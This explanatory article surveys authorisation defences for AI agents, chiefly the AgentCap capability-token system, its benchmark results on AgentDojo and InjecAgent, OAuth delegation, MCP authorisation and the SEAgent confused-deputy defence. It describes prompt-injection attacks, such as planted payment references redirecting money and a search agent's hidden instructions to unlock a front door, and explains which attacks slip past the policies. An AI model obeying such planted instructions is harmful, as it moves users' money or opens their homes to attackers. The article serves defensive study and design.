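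The toolkit now gets its tools from Stripe's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to services. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* announced that from December this server would accept only agent-tagged keys, not ordinary ones, or a person's login through OAuth, a standard for granting an application access without sharing a password. One tool on the server, "stripe_api_write", can make many different changes to an account. With a person's login, creating a refund through this tool requires that person's confirmation, but cancelling a subscription does not. Stripe writes, "Confirmation depends on the action, not only the tool name." This is a step towards authorising each call, but it distinguishes only between kinds of action and does not check whether a refund of a particular size on a particular order is right.

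### Is authorisation the integrator's job?

LangChain's *Security policy* largely leaves authorisation to developers, who should limit permissions to what their application needs and assume that a model may use any access its credentials allow. LangChain's *Responsible Disclosure* excludes problems that affect only LangChain's users and involve no vulnerability under LangChain's control. This division of labour is reasonable because the maintainers of a general framework cannot know which accounts a particular shop pays. Some integrators do take on the work. Stripe's *Guardrails for money movement* describes how the team behind Portia AI, another open-source agent framework, explored building a refund agent with an emphasis on human control. Mellafe Zuvic presents the findings about the toolkits as documented design choices that the maintainers could harden, not as security flaws in the usual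 sense.

The advice to limit credentials is sound, but it doesn't solve the problem for an agent that pays suppliers. That agent needs a credential that can make payments, and unless the payment service can restrict the credential by destination, the agent can also use it to pay an attacker. Read-only access, which LangChain recommends where possible, would stop the agent from doing its job.

The maintainers can insist that a shop has a policy without knowing its suppliers. A framework could let developers mark a tool as one that moves money, then refuse to run it until they supplied a rule for its arguments. Developers who forgot the rule would find out the first time they tested the agent, whereas under the present defaults the agent works normally until it is given a stranger's account number. This would mean extra setup, even for prototypes that never touch real money. Stripe's approval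 rules protect a business without Stripe knowing its suppliers, but by default a person has to review every payout an agent requests.

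## AgentCap: a separate grant for every tool call

ScopeGate compares each payout with a list of verified accounts, so a business has to add a new payee to the list before paying them. AgentCap, which Aravinda Kashyap Kabbinamakki Suresh and Peng Gao of Virginia Tech presented in *AGENTCAP* in November 2026, can allow a payment to a new account if the user named that account. It also replaces the agent's standing credentials with a fresh capability token for every call. Each token is a signed record that permits one action on one resource and soon expires.

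The agent reaches its tools through a wrapper, which passes each proposed call to a policy engine (the decision point). The policy engine either issues a token or refuses. If it issues a token, a gateway in front of the tool (the enforcement point) verifies the token and forwards the call. AgentCap has no step for referring a doubtful call to a person.

### A rent payment, from proposal to token

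Suppose a user asks a banking agent to send £700 to account 5521 for rent. *AGENTCAP* gives an example grant, "send_money", that would govern this payment. It covers the action "write" on the resource "bank_account/transfers" and accepts two declared intents, "pay_bill" and "send_payment". The agent must have a trust score of at least 0.8 and already hold a token for "get_balance", the tool that reads the account balance. A token under this grant lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. The grant also belongs to the exclusion group "financial_write" and marks the recipient for a provenance check, which examines where a value came from.

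The agent gets a token for the balance and reads it. It then proposes a call to "send_money" with recipient 5521, amount 700 and the declared intent "send_payment", which the model picks from a short list in the tool's description. The policy engine tests seven conditions in order:

1. The agent is not in the sandbox, where AgentCap confines agents whose trust score has fallen too far.
2. The tool corresponds to a capability in the policy's catalogue.
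3. The recipient has acceptable provenance. Account 5521 appears in the user's request, so it passes.
4. The declared intent is on the grant's list.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent holds a valid token for every prerequisite, here "get_balance", in the same session.
7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination with others the agent holds in that session.

If any condition fails, the engine refuses, logs the reason and lowers the agent's trust score. The agent also receives the reason and can try another way to do the task. If all seven hold, the engine signs a token with these fields:

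| Field | In the rent payment |
|---|---|
| Token identifier | A unique label |
| Agent | The banking agent |
| Action | write |
| Resource | bank_account/transfers |
| Declared intent | send_payment |
| Session | The current session |
| Trust score when issued | About 0.8 |
| Time of issue and expiry | 30 seconds apart |
| Call budget | 1 |
| Prerequisites | get_balance |
| Exclusion groups | financial_write |
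| Audit reference | The log entry for this decision |

The signature lets the gateway detect any change to the token without contacting the engine. The gateway also checks that the token has not expired or been revoked, that it has budget left, and that the agent presenting it is the one named in it. Finally, the gateway compares the action and resource in the token with those in the call.

The token does not contain the recipient or the amount. The engine examines the recipient before issuing the token, but the token would also match a payment to any other account, because the action and resource are the same. The design therefore relies on the wrapper to forward exactly the call the engine approved, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao list the wrapper among the components they trust. Other designs enforce this match. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur,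 Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes IntentFlow, a monitor that computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the approved tool name and arguments. It computes the hash again just before execution and refuses the call if the two differ. The token proposed in *Insuring Every Action* (2026) also includes a hash of the exact action.

The example grant also sets no limit on the amount, and AgentCap's policy grammar has no field for one. A policy can require the amount to come from a trusted source, but a limit like ScopeGate's 500 would have to be set elsewhere, perhaps at the bank. AgentCap's budget counts calls, so a budget of one allows a single payment of any size.

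### Where the account number came from

While reading past transactions, the agent might find a payment reference in which someone has written an instruction to send money to account 9900. The model may then be misled into proposing a well-formed payment with an acceptable intent. The provenance check refuses the payment because account 9900 appears only in a field that the policy marks as untrusted.

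The person writing the policy has to supply these labels, which mark the user's instruction and certain fields that the application controls as trusted, and free text returned by tools as untrusted. While the agent works, AgentCap records which values each source has supplied. It rejects a protected argument only if every source that supplied it is untrusted, so no model has to judge whether a message looks malicious. An account number that appears in both the user's request and a stranger's message is still acceptable.

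Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* why such a check has to treat each argument separately. If a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss, the page should determine the body of the email but not the recipient. A rule that treats the call as a whole either blocks the task or lets the page choose the recipient. They prove that in some environments every monitor with one label per tool makes one of these two errors, while rules for individual arguments avoid both.

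Good labels are hard to produce automatically. When Fan and colleagues had software label 20 real tools, it identified an argument's role correctly 87.1% of the time and its provenance 77.4% of the time. AgentCap avoids those errors by having people write the labels, but they still have to decide which sources to trust. For example, when a user writes "pay the December bill", the account number is in the bill, not the request. If the policy trusts bills, an attacker can redirect the payment with a forged one, but a policy that doesn't trust them will block this ordinary request.

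A value can be correctly labelled as trusted and still not be the one the user wanted. Ameur and colleagues built 50 cases in which the wrong value came from trusted material. In one, the user asked for a message to their manager and the agent took the legal team's address from the company directory. A monitor that checked only provenance let all 50 calls through. AgentCap was not in the test, but its provenance check would also accept that address if the policy trusted the directory. IntentFlow blocked all 50 calls because it also compares each value with the user's request. In this test, however, it was given a correct statement of what the user had authorised.

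AgentCap's declared intent does not solve this problem, because the model supplies it. A misled agent that proposes a payment to account 9900 can accurately declare "send_payment". *AGENTCAP* acknowledges that the declaration is not reliable evidence of a benign purpose. The declaration ties each token to one of the purposes listed in the policy. In a separate test, Ameur and colleagues found that a check that only matched the tool to the requested action stopped none of 200 attacks, because each attack used a suitable tool with a wrong argument. The declared intent may be more useful to someone reading the log afterwards.

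### Combining grants and passing them on

Some harms require two permissions. A support agent may need both to read customer records and to email outside addresses, but together these permissions let it leak the records. An AgentCap policy can list groups of capabilities that an agent may not hold together, and the engine refuses any token that would complete a group. This partly addresses the accumulation problem that Surapani and colleagues found no family of mechanisms had fully solved. Data the agent has read stays in the model's context after a 30-second token expires, so an implementation meant to prevent leaks has to count expired tokens too.

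The policy compiler turns a rule against three or more groups into rules against each pair, so a developer who wants to forbid only the full set of three also forbids any two of them. This error is safe, but it can block legitimate work.

An agent can also delegate a grant to another agent in the same session. If the parent token has action *a*, resource *r*, budget *b*, expiry *e* and remaining depth *d*, the child token's values must satisfy:

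*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*

The action and resource stay fixed, the budget and lifetime cannot grow, and the depth must fall with every handover. A token with a depth of 0 cannot be handed over, so a starting depth of 3 allows at most three handovers. The delegating agent signs each handover, and the policy must contain a rule that permits its type of agent to delegate to the other type. When the last agent uses its token, the gateway follows the chain back to the original token, checking every signature and limit and whether anybody has revoked a token in the chain. It never relies on an earlier check, in keeping with complete mediation.

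Keeping the resource fixed makes the comparison simple, but it rules out a useful kind of attenuation. A supervisor agent with the "send_money" grant can give a helper less time, but it can't restrict the helper to paying the landlord. The budget inequality applies to each child separately, so a parent with a budget of five could give five calls to each of two children. To keep the total at five, the gateway has to charge both children's calls to the parent's budget. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave delegation between separately administered agents and servers to future work.

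### What three refusals do to an agent

The trust score is a number between 0 and 1 that AgentCap keeps for each agent. By default it starts at 0.8. A normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, and an anomaly removes 30% of the score. Anomalies include the engine's refusals and any executed calls that the surrounding software labels as anomalous. Three in a row have this effect:

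- 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.560
- 0.560 × 0.7 = 0.392
- 0.392 × 0.7 = 0.274

After the second anomaly, AgentCap revokes the agent's permission to write. After the third, the score is below 0.3, and AgentCap revokes all the agent's tokens and sandboxes it.

These defaults are harsh when combined with the example grant, which requires a score of 0.8. After a single refusal, the agent could not get a payment token until it had 79 normal outcomes in a row, which would raise its score from 0.560 back to 0.8. Even a harmless slip, such as proposing the payment before reading the balance, would cause such a refusal. Planted text could also make an agent lose its permissions by leading it to make proposals that the engine refuses, since each refusal lowers the score.

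Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 configurations of the starting score, the two rates and the thresholds. Agents reached the sandbox after one to ten anomalies, and AgentCap approved the legitimate request included in each trial. These trials are too small to show how often the score would penalise an honest agent over weeks of work.

### Tests on AgentDojo and InjecAgent

The main evaluation uses two public benchmarks for indirect prompt injection. The first, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), simulates environments for office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking. The agent receives a user's task, such as paying the bill in a certain file, and tries to complete it with working tools. Some of the data those tools return contains an attacker's instruction, such as to send money to the attacker's account. Ordinary code then checks whether the agent completed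 the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was met, mainly by inspecting the state of the environment.

Each case in AgentDojo pairs a user task with an attacker's goal from the same environment. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 cases, with six attacker goals in the office environment. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* lists 14 office goals for a later version. Pairing the eight additional goals with the 40 office user tasks adds 320 cases, which gives the 949 in AgentCap's evaluation.

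The second benchmark, *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), is narrower. It combines 17 user tasks with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. Thirty of the instructions cause direct harm, for example by unlocking the user's front door, and 32 steal data. Each case starts with a prepared tool response that contains the attacker's instruction, and the benchmark tests what the agent does next. A data theft counts as successful only if the agent retrieves the data and sends it to the attacker. InjecAgent doesn't measure whether agents complete their users' tasks, so Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao built 51 clean cases from its user tasks to measure this.

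They ran every test with and without AgentCap, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the newer GPT-5.4 with its reasoning turned off:

| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without → with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without → with | Fall in completion on clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |
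| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 69.92% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 69.92% | 2.0 points |

Each condition had only one run. This matters little for the falls in attack success, most of which involve hundreds of cases, but the losses of utility on clean tasks are much less certain because they involve so few. On AgentDojo's 97 clean tasks, utility fell by 3.1 and 7.2 points, or three and seven tasks. On InjecAgent's 51 clean cases, it fell by two cases and one. GPT-5.4's answers vary between runs, so a repeat could easily change those counts. The abstract of *AGENTCAP* states that utility under attack stays within 4.18 points of the unprotected agents, but the largest measured loss of utility is the 7.2 points on clean tasks.

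Absolute attack success rates also depend on the setup. For the same version of GPT-4o, Inspect Evals lists 47.69% on AgentDojo's leaderboard and 31.4% in its own implementation. The paired comparisons in the table are therefore more informative than comparisons with figures from other papers.

The checks add very little delay. Median times were 66.9 microseconds to issue a token, 79.9 to verify one and 151.4 to verify a three-level delegation chain. Together, issuing and verifying a token add about 0.15 milliseconds, far less than a language model takes to write the call.

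Five smaller scenarios tested individual mechanisms. In one, AgentCap issued the four of eight available capabilities that a task needed, and in another it blocked three malicious calls that an agent with ambient authority could make. It also rejected nine attempts to widen delegated grants or reuse them in unrelated sessions. These results show that the code follows its specification, but they provide less evidence about whether a real organisation could write an adequate policy.

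### The attacks that still succeeded

With GPT-4o, about 48 attacks on AgentDojo and 91 on InjecAgent succeeded despite AgentCap. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao sort them into three groups.

In the first group, the attacker wanted the agent to write something. In one AgentDojo attack, the attacker tries to make the agent tell the user to visit a particular hotel. The agent can do this in its reply without calling a tool, so a gateway in front of the tools has nothing to block.

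In the second, the attacker supplied an argument that the policy did not protect. The example grant, for instance, protects the recipient of a payment but not the amount.

In the third, the policy protected the argument, but the attacker's value arrived through a field that nobody had labelled. The provenance check depends on those labels being complete.

*AGENTCAP* classifies the second and third groups as policy gaps rather than enforcement failures. Developers can use this distinction to identify what to repair, though the user suffers the same loss either way.

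The zeros for GPT-5.4 reflect the model as well as the policy. Both models ran under the same policies and faced the same planted instructions. The engine applies fixed rules, so the gaps that let GPT-4o's calls through were also there for GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 proposed no calls that used them. Another model, or GPT-5.4 facing different planted text, might propose a call that the policy fails to cover.

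### The comparison with Progent

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also ran GPT-4o on AgentDojo with Progent, an earlier system in which a language model writes the policy from the user's request. They report that the two systems had matching attack success rates but that agents completed more tasks with AgentCap:

| Tasks completed | AgentCap | Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Clean tasks | 78.35% | 68.04% |
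| Under attack | 74.88% | 59.64% |

Their explanation is that Progent's generated policies often restrict an argument to the values the model expected from the request, which blocks legitimate calls that use other values, while AgentCap accepts any value with trusted support. This is plausible, but AgentCap also used policies that people had written in advance for each environment, while Progent had to generate one for each request. The comparison therefore reflects the benefit of careful human-written policies at least as much as the benefit of tokens.

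Shi, He and colleagues (2025) report better figures in *Progent*, with attack success on AgentDojo falling from 39.9% to 1.0% and little effect on completed tasks. They left out two travel attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, arguing that an attacker who controls the hotel information could mislead a person just as well. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao restored both. With 20 user tasks each, these attacks make up 40 of the 949 cases (4.2%), so they could account for most of the difference between Progent's 1.0% and a rate near AgentCap's 5.09%.

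One Slack attack may also have distorted the comparison. AgentDojo's code counts that attack as successful whenever the attacker's call appears in the record, even if a monitor blocked the call. Shi and colleagues corrected those results by hand. *AGENTCAP* defines success as an executed action but doesn't mention making the same correction for its run of Progent. Without that correction, its results overstate how many attacks Progent let through.

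### A delete permission that no agent could use

Each AgentCap policy is a short structured text, so software can examine it before deployment. AgentCap's static analyser does this without running the agent. It checks every pair of capabilities to see whether an agent could hold both at once, and looks for pairs that combine access to sensitive data with a way to send it out. It also checks whether an agent could obtain all the capabilities needed for each workflow (a legitimate task the developer has described).

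The eight capabilities in a customer-service policy form 28 pairs. The analyser found that the policy prohibited six of these pairs and that no permitted pair combined sensitive data with outside communication. It also found that no agent could ever use the permission "delete_customer", so the engine would refuse every request to delete a customer. The policy required an agent to hold certain other capabilities first, but its exclusion rules prevented the agent from holding them together with "delete_customer".

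Staff would have noticed this mistake the first time a deletion failed. The search for dangerous pairs is more valuable because mistakes that allow access can go unnoticed, as Saltzer and Schroeder argued. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found a similar conflict in their banking policy and corrected it. The analyser then checked all 55 pairs of the policy's 11 capabilities. It found nine prohibited pairs and no route for leaking data, and confirmed that all six workflows were possible.

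The analyser did not flag the gaps behind the remaining GPT-4o attacks because it only checks which capabilities can coexist, and those attacks depended on unprotected arguments and unlabelled fields. *AGENTCAP* suggests extending the analyser to cover these gaps. Solver-based tools can check a wider range of policy properties by searching for any request that breaks them.

### Fixed attacks and known tasks

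AgentDojo's standard attack is a planted message telling the agent that it must do the attacker's task before the user's. A low success rate for this attack is not strong evidence for a particular design. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) achieved a 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without any policy or tokens, by having a second language model remove suspicious instructions from tool outputs. Their agents completed 74.09% of tasks when there was no attack and 69.15% under attack. They concluded that the benchmark's attacks were too weak and that some of its success measures were flawed.

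Debenedetti and colleagues had warned that a fixed set of attacks was not enough and designed AgentDojo so that others could add to it. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that attacks developed for the model under test raised the success rate in the office environment from 11% to 81%. In a separate test of five attacker goals, the average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% when the testers made 25 attempts. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that testing with fixed attack texts overstates the protection many defences give, although Progent held up well.

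AgentCap has not been tested against adaptive attackers, which Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao list as future work. Because the engine sits outside the model, different wording cannot change its decision on a call whose arguments and provenance stay the same. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* strengthens the case for this design. It describes a public contest in which more than 400 participants found at least one successful attack against each of 13 frontier models. But an attacker who can influence which calls a model proposes may eventually get it to propose one that the policy does not cover.

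Like Tran-Truong and colleagues' monitor, AgentCap depends heavily on the people who write the policy. For every tool, they must choose the acceptable intents and prerequisites, decide which arguments to protect, and label the sources that may supply them. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote their AgentDojo policies from the tool schemas and the descriptions of the user tasks, then froze them before the runs. They included no rules aimed at particular attack texts, which makes the attack results more credible. The figures for completed tasks are probably a best case, because a company has to write its policy before it knows what its customers will ask for. Even though they knew the tools and user tasks in advance, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao left some arguments unprotected and some fields unlabelled.

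## Agent accounts and delegation tokens: recording who acted for whom

Every AgentCap token identifies the agent that may use it, and the gateway can trace a delegated token back to its source. Ordinary service logs often record much less. If a company's three agents all use one API key to reach its invoice system, the log shows only the key when one of them approves an invoice. The entry would be the same for any of the three agents, or for an employee who had copied the key.

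When an agent works in a person's own account, its actions are logged as that person's. If Priya in finance signs in and lets an agent work in her session, every approval appears under her name, whether she or the agent made it. Kiro reportedly had its engineer's permissions in much the same way.

The *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* calls this impersonation. The report, by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, is a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), which develops digital identity standards. It compares impersonation to giving a friend your personal entry code for a night club. The club can't tell which of you came in, and you can't shut the friend out without changing your own code. Under the report's definition of delegation, the agent's permission must be separately revocable, and anyone reading the log must be able to tell that it was the agent who used it.

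Few companies seem able to trace all their agents' actions to a human sponsor. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and Strata, which sells identity software, 28% said they could do so everywhere. That figure excludes companies that can do it in all but one old system. It also reflects what organisations believe about their logs, which an auditor could test by picking 50 actions from last month and asking for the agent and sponsor behind each.

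### One approval through OAuth token exchange

RFC 8693, published in 2020, defines token exchange, OAuth's standard way to record delegation. A program that has received a token sends it to the authorisation server, which issues tokens, and asks for a new one. The request can include both a subject token, which represents the person the program is working for, and an actor token, which identifies the program. The program can also specify which service will receive the new token (the audience) and which operations the token should allow (the scope).

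Suppose Priya asks a planning agent to review July's supplier invoices and approve the routine ones. The planner hands the approvals to a sub-agent, the checker, which calls the company's invoice service.

1. Priya signs in, and the authorisation server issues a token for the planner to accept.
2. The planner sends the server Priya's token as the subject token and its own as the actor token. It asks for a token addressed to the checker, without permission to edit supplier records.
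3. The checker sends the server the token it has just received, together with its own. It asks for a token addressed to the invoice service that allows only approvals.

At each exchange the server verifies both tokens and decides, under its own policy, whether this agent may act for Priya with the scope it wants. The three tokens look like this:

| Token | Subject | Actor | Audience | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
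| Priya to planner | Priya | None | Planner | Read and approve invoices, edit suppliers |
| Planner to checker | Priya | Planner | Checker | Read and approve invoices |
| Checker to invoice service | Priya | Checker, with planner nested inside | Invoice service | Approve invoices |

In the third token, the fields for subject, audience, scope and actor would read roughly as follows:

```
"sub": "priya",
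"aud": "invoice-service",
"scope": "invoices:approve",
"act": { "sub": "checker", "act": { "sub": "planner" } }
```

The invoice service can now log that the checker approved invoice 204 for Priya, and that the planner had passed on the task.

The value of this record depends on choices the standard leaves open. The actor token is optional, and a server that doesn't require one can issue an ordinary token in Priya's name, which allows impersonation again. The standard also doesn't require the scope to shrink at each hop, so the server's policy has to enforce that. Under the standard, services must base access decisions only on the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors, such as the planner, are recorded only for information. A service that follows the standard will therefore not treat the planner's lack of authority to make an approval as a reason to refuse it.

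In *Delegated Authority Evaluations*, a DIF comparison of authorisation standards, Zagidulin and Caballero (2026) note that most OAuth deployments still issue bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. A thief using the checker's token therefore appears in the log as the checker. The DPoP extension makes the client sign each request with a private key, and a stolen token is useless without that key. Because a cleverly worded prompt may get an agent to reveal a secret, Zagidulin and Caballero want a separate, more predictable component to hold the key. They also know of no deployment that exposes the full chain of actors, although an authorisation server could record it.

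### What the Model Context Protocol covers

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits. The current revision of the protocol dates from 28 July 2026, and the maintainers aim to release the next on 30 March 2027.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. For servers that support it over the web, the specification sets out an OAuth flow. A client that calls without a token gets a refusal with directions for finding the authorisation server. The user then approves access in a browser, and the client receives a token for that MCP server, which it must include in every later request.

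The strictest rules concern a token's audience, meaning the server it was issued for. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to reject any token that the authorisation server did not issue for it, and forbids it from passing a client's token on to another service. An MCP server in front of the company's invoice system therefore needs a separate token for that system. A token that leaks from one server is then useless at the others.

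The specification lets each server define what a scope means. Its own example, "files:write", doesn't name a file. A server may work out the required scope from a call's arguments but doesn't have to, so a request to pay the wrong account can carry a valid token.

Scopes also tend to accumulate. When a call needs more than the token allows, the server can name the missing scope in its reply, and the client then asks for a new token. Under the specification, the client requests the missing scope along with all the scopes it requested before, so that it doesn't lose permissions it needs for other operations. This avoids repeated interruptions, but an agent that needed write access once may keep it for the rest of a long task.

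Servers that run on the user's own machine and communicate through standard input and output do not use the flow. They take their credentials from the environment, so the developer decides which secrets are there. A secret that grants broad access is risky if an agent can reach it, as the PocketOS case showed.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't yet have a standard way to represent Priya's chain. In August, its maintainers described its authorisation as "built around a person approving access in a browser" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Their roadmap, last updated on 16 November, adds that existing servers rely on pasted API keys and long-lived tokens, and lists agent identity, narrower authority for sub-agents and RFC 8693 token exchange as future work (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *MCP's Auth Hardening*, a commentary on the July revision by the security vendor Tigera, also places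 agent identity, delegation, audit and per-request authorisation outside the specification. For per-request authorisation, this is true of the decision to allow a particular action, but the server must still validate a token on every request.

### Accounts for agents: Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Companies can already give agents their own accounts. Microsoft Entra Agent ID extends Entra, the directory in which many businesses keep their employees' accounts. Microsoft's documentation for the public preview, which began in November 2025, describes four kinds of object:

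| Object | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Agent identity blueprint | A template for one kind of agent, which also holds the credentials |
| Blueprint principal | The blueprint's presence in a particular organisation's directory, used to create agent identities there |
| Agent identity | The account of an individual agent, to which administrators assign permissions |
| Agent user | An optional user account paired with one agent identity, for services that expect a user, such as email |

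An agent can work under its own permissions or on behalf of a signed-in user. Each agent identity has a sponsor, a person or group who answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether to keep it. Owners handle the technical administration, so the sponsor doesn't need to know how to configure the agent and can be, for example, the finance manager who wanted it. If the company in the example had given the checker an identity here, an investigator could trace the log entry to the agent and then to its sponsor.

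The agent identity has no password or key of its own. The software that runs the agent authenticates with the blueprint's credential and then obtains a token for that identity. A company with forty invoice agents therefore has one credential to protect and replace instead of forty, and disabling the blueprint stops all the agents.

This arrangement also concentrates risk, because whoever controls the blueprint's credential can obtain tokens for every agent identity created from it, with whatever permissions administrators have given each. The logs would then record an attacker's actions under the name of an agent that had done nothing. Microsoft advises against using client secrets, which are essentially passwords for software, in production. It recommends certificates or managed identities, whose keys Azure manages. A company can also limit the damage by using different blueprints for agents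 with very different powers, so that a credential for agents that summarise meetings can't be used to obtain a token for one that approves payments.

### The authority of a whole chain

A record of the chain becomes more useful if it also limits what the last agent can do. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, states a simple rule for this. An agent's effective authority is the intersection of the capabilities held at every link in its chain, counting only those that have not expired. If *C*ᵢ is the set of capabilities at link *i* and *e*ᵢ(*c*) is the time at which capability *c* expires there, the authority at time *t* is:

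*A*(*t*) = ⋂ᵢ { *c* ∈ *C*ᵢ : *t* < *e*ᵢ(*c*) }

A permission with a limit, such as approving invoices up to £800, counts as the set of all approvals up to that amount, so the lowest limit in the chain wins. Suppose Priya, the planner and the checker hold the following at 10:20:

| Capability | Priya | Planner | Checker | Effective authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve invoices | Up to £5,000, until 17:00 | Up to £800, until 11:00 | Up to £1,000, until 10:30 | Up to £800 |
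| Export invoices | Until 17:00 | Until 10:15 | Until 10:30 | None |
| Read payroll | None | Until 11:00 | Until 10:30 | None |

The checker can't approve an invoice for £900, even though its own limit is £1,000. It could have exported invoices until 10:15, when the planner's permission expired. It can't read payroll on Priya's behalf because she doesn't have that access. Its remaining authority expires at 10:30.

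If every grant were narrower than its parent and expired no later, the last link would already equal the intersection. The intersection rule matters because agents often have standing permissions of their own, like the two payroll permissions here. Tallam's prototype applied the rule correctly in every trial and reached decisions in a few millionths of a second. Tallam argues that the design is correct but gives no formal proof, and has not yet tested the full system on a benchmark with live agents.

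The rule's result also depends on where the chain begins. If the chain for the £40 kettle refund started with the customer, who can't spend the shop's money, the intersection would be empty and the refund would fail. The chain has to start with the shop, and the customer's order limits which refund the agent may make.

### When every identity is correct

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, give an example in which accurate agent names don't help. A household system has a smart lock agent that can open the front door. The user installs a third-party web search agent with hidden instructions to ask the other agents to unlock the door. The search agent has no access to the lock, but the smart lock agent carries out its request.

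Each agent could have its own account in this system, and the log could correctly record that the smart lock agent, which had permission to open the door, opened it. This is Hardy's confused deputy again, with a message from the search agent in place of a file name. The intersection rule would refuse the call because the search agent can't unlock doors, but only if the system treats a message between agents as a link in the delegation chain. If the smart lock agent acts under its own permission alone, the system never checks what the search agent is allowed to do.

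SEAgent, the defence that Ji and colleagues built, supplies that link. It maintains a graph of the messages, tool calls and results in the current round of work. People, with help from a language model, label each agent as trusted or unverified and each tool by its sensitivity. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the paths in the graph against a set of policies. In the household example, it finds a path from the unverified search agent through the smart lock agent to the tool that unlocks the door. SEAgent blocks the call because a policy denies every path from an unverified agent to a tool with a sensitivity above low.

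Ji and colleagues support SEAgent's defence against confused deputies with this one case study, because they found no large benchmark for the problem. Their measurements cover attacks that use planted instructions. On AgentDojo, the success rate of these attacks fell from 39.14% to 0%. It was also 0% on an extended version of InjecAgent that included poisoned document databases.

SEAgent raised no false alarms on legitimate tasks that needed one or two tools, and its false-alarm rate on longer tasks was 5.13%. Both false alarms occurred when an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in a real deployment. That would remove these false alarms, but because anyone can edit Wikipedia, it would also let text planted there influence sensitive tools.

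SEAgent's effect on agents that legitimately work together is less clear. Ji and colleagues ran two multi-agent scenarios, about travel and mortgages, but they used simulated tools and did not apply labels or enforce policies. The runs measured speed and task completion, and could not show how often the rule about unverified agents blocks useful cooperation. SEAgent also allows any action that no policy matches, so an action that should be blocked will go through if nobody wrote a policy for it.

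### Should access depend on identity at all?

Entra and most OAuth deployments first establish who is calling. The two DIF reports favour starting with the authority for the particular request. According to Bucci and colleagues, a service should ask, "Can you prove to me that this request is authorized?"

Their main argument is based on the confused deputy problem. In a capability design, the search agent would have to send the smart lock agent a capability for the door, which it does not have.

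Bucci and colleagues also doubt that an agent's identity is very useful. Some agents exist for only a few seconds, so creating an account for each is impractical. An agent can't be punished or sued, so responsibility has to fall on the person who gave it the task or on whoever supplied the agent. They compare this to a car hitting yours at a traffic light, when you want to know who was driving and have little interest in the car's vehicle identification number.

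The strongest argument for identity-based authorisation is accountability. Zagidulin and Caballero examined two capability standards, zCaps and UCAN, in which every delegation is signed. An auditor can follow the signatures from key to key, but neither standard distinguishes an agent from the company that operates it. Identity-based systems can record that difference. They also have richer languages for conditions such as working hours. The capability standards reserve space for such conditions but define almost no vocabulary for them.

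Designers also disagree about attenuation, the rule that each delegated scope must be a subset of the one above it. AAuth, a draft protocol for agents by one of OAuth's co-authors, deliberately lets an agent further down some chains have a scope that breaks this rule. Instead, a server acting for the user evaluates each step against the purpose of the task. This suits a travel agent whose booking service needs access to airline records that the traveller could never see. But software can check whether one scope is a subset of another, whereas the server's evaluation of purpose depends on a policy that the protocol doesn't define.

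Zagidulin and Caballero scored the standards on seven required criteria. Only zCaps and UCAN passed all five criteria that concern the mechanics of delegation, and no standard passed all seven. The criteria largely follow a list of sharing requirements that Bucci and colleagues use to argue for capabilities, so it is not surprising that capability standards did well. Zagidulin and Caballero favour capabilities themselves, so the failings they found in capability standards are more persuasive.

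Bucci and colleagues' statement that capability systems resist confused deputies "by construction" holds only if the smart lock agent uses the capability that came with the request. If it keeps a general capability for every door and uses it whenever another agent asks, the confusion returns. Bucci and colleagues acknowledge this for grants that cover several resources, and say that the holder should first derive a narrower grant for the one resource it means to use.

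AgentCap can stop an agent from passing a grant further by limiting the depth of delegation tokens. The DIF reports object to such bans because an agent that can't delegate can still share its secret or relay another agent's requests, and the log will then attribute the other agent's actions to the agent that holds the grant. This is a good argument against relying on a ban to contain authority. AgentCap avoids part of the problem by checking that the agent presenting a token is the one named in it, but that agent could still relay requests.

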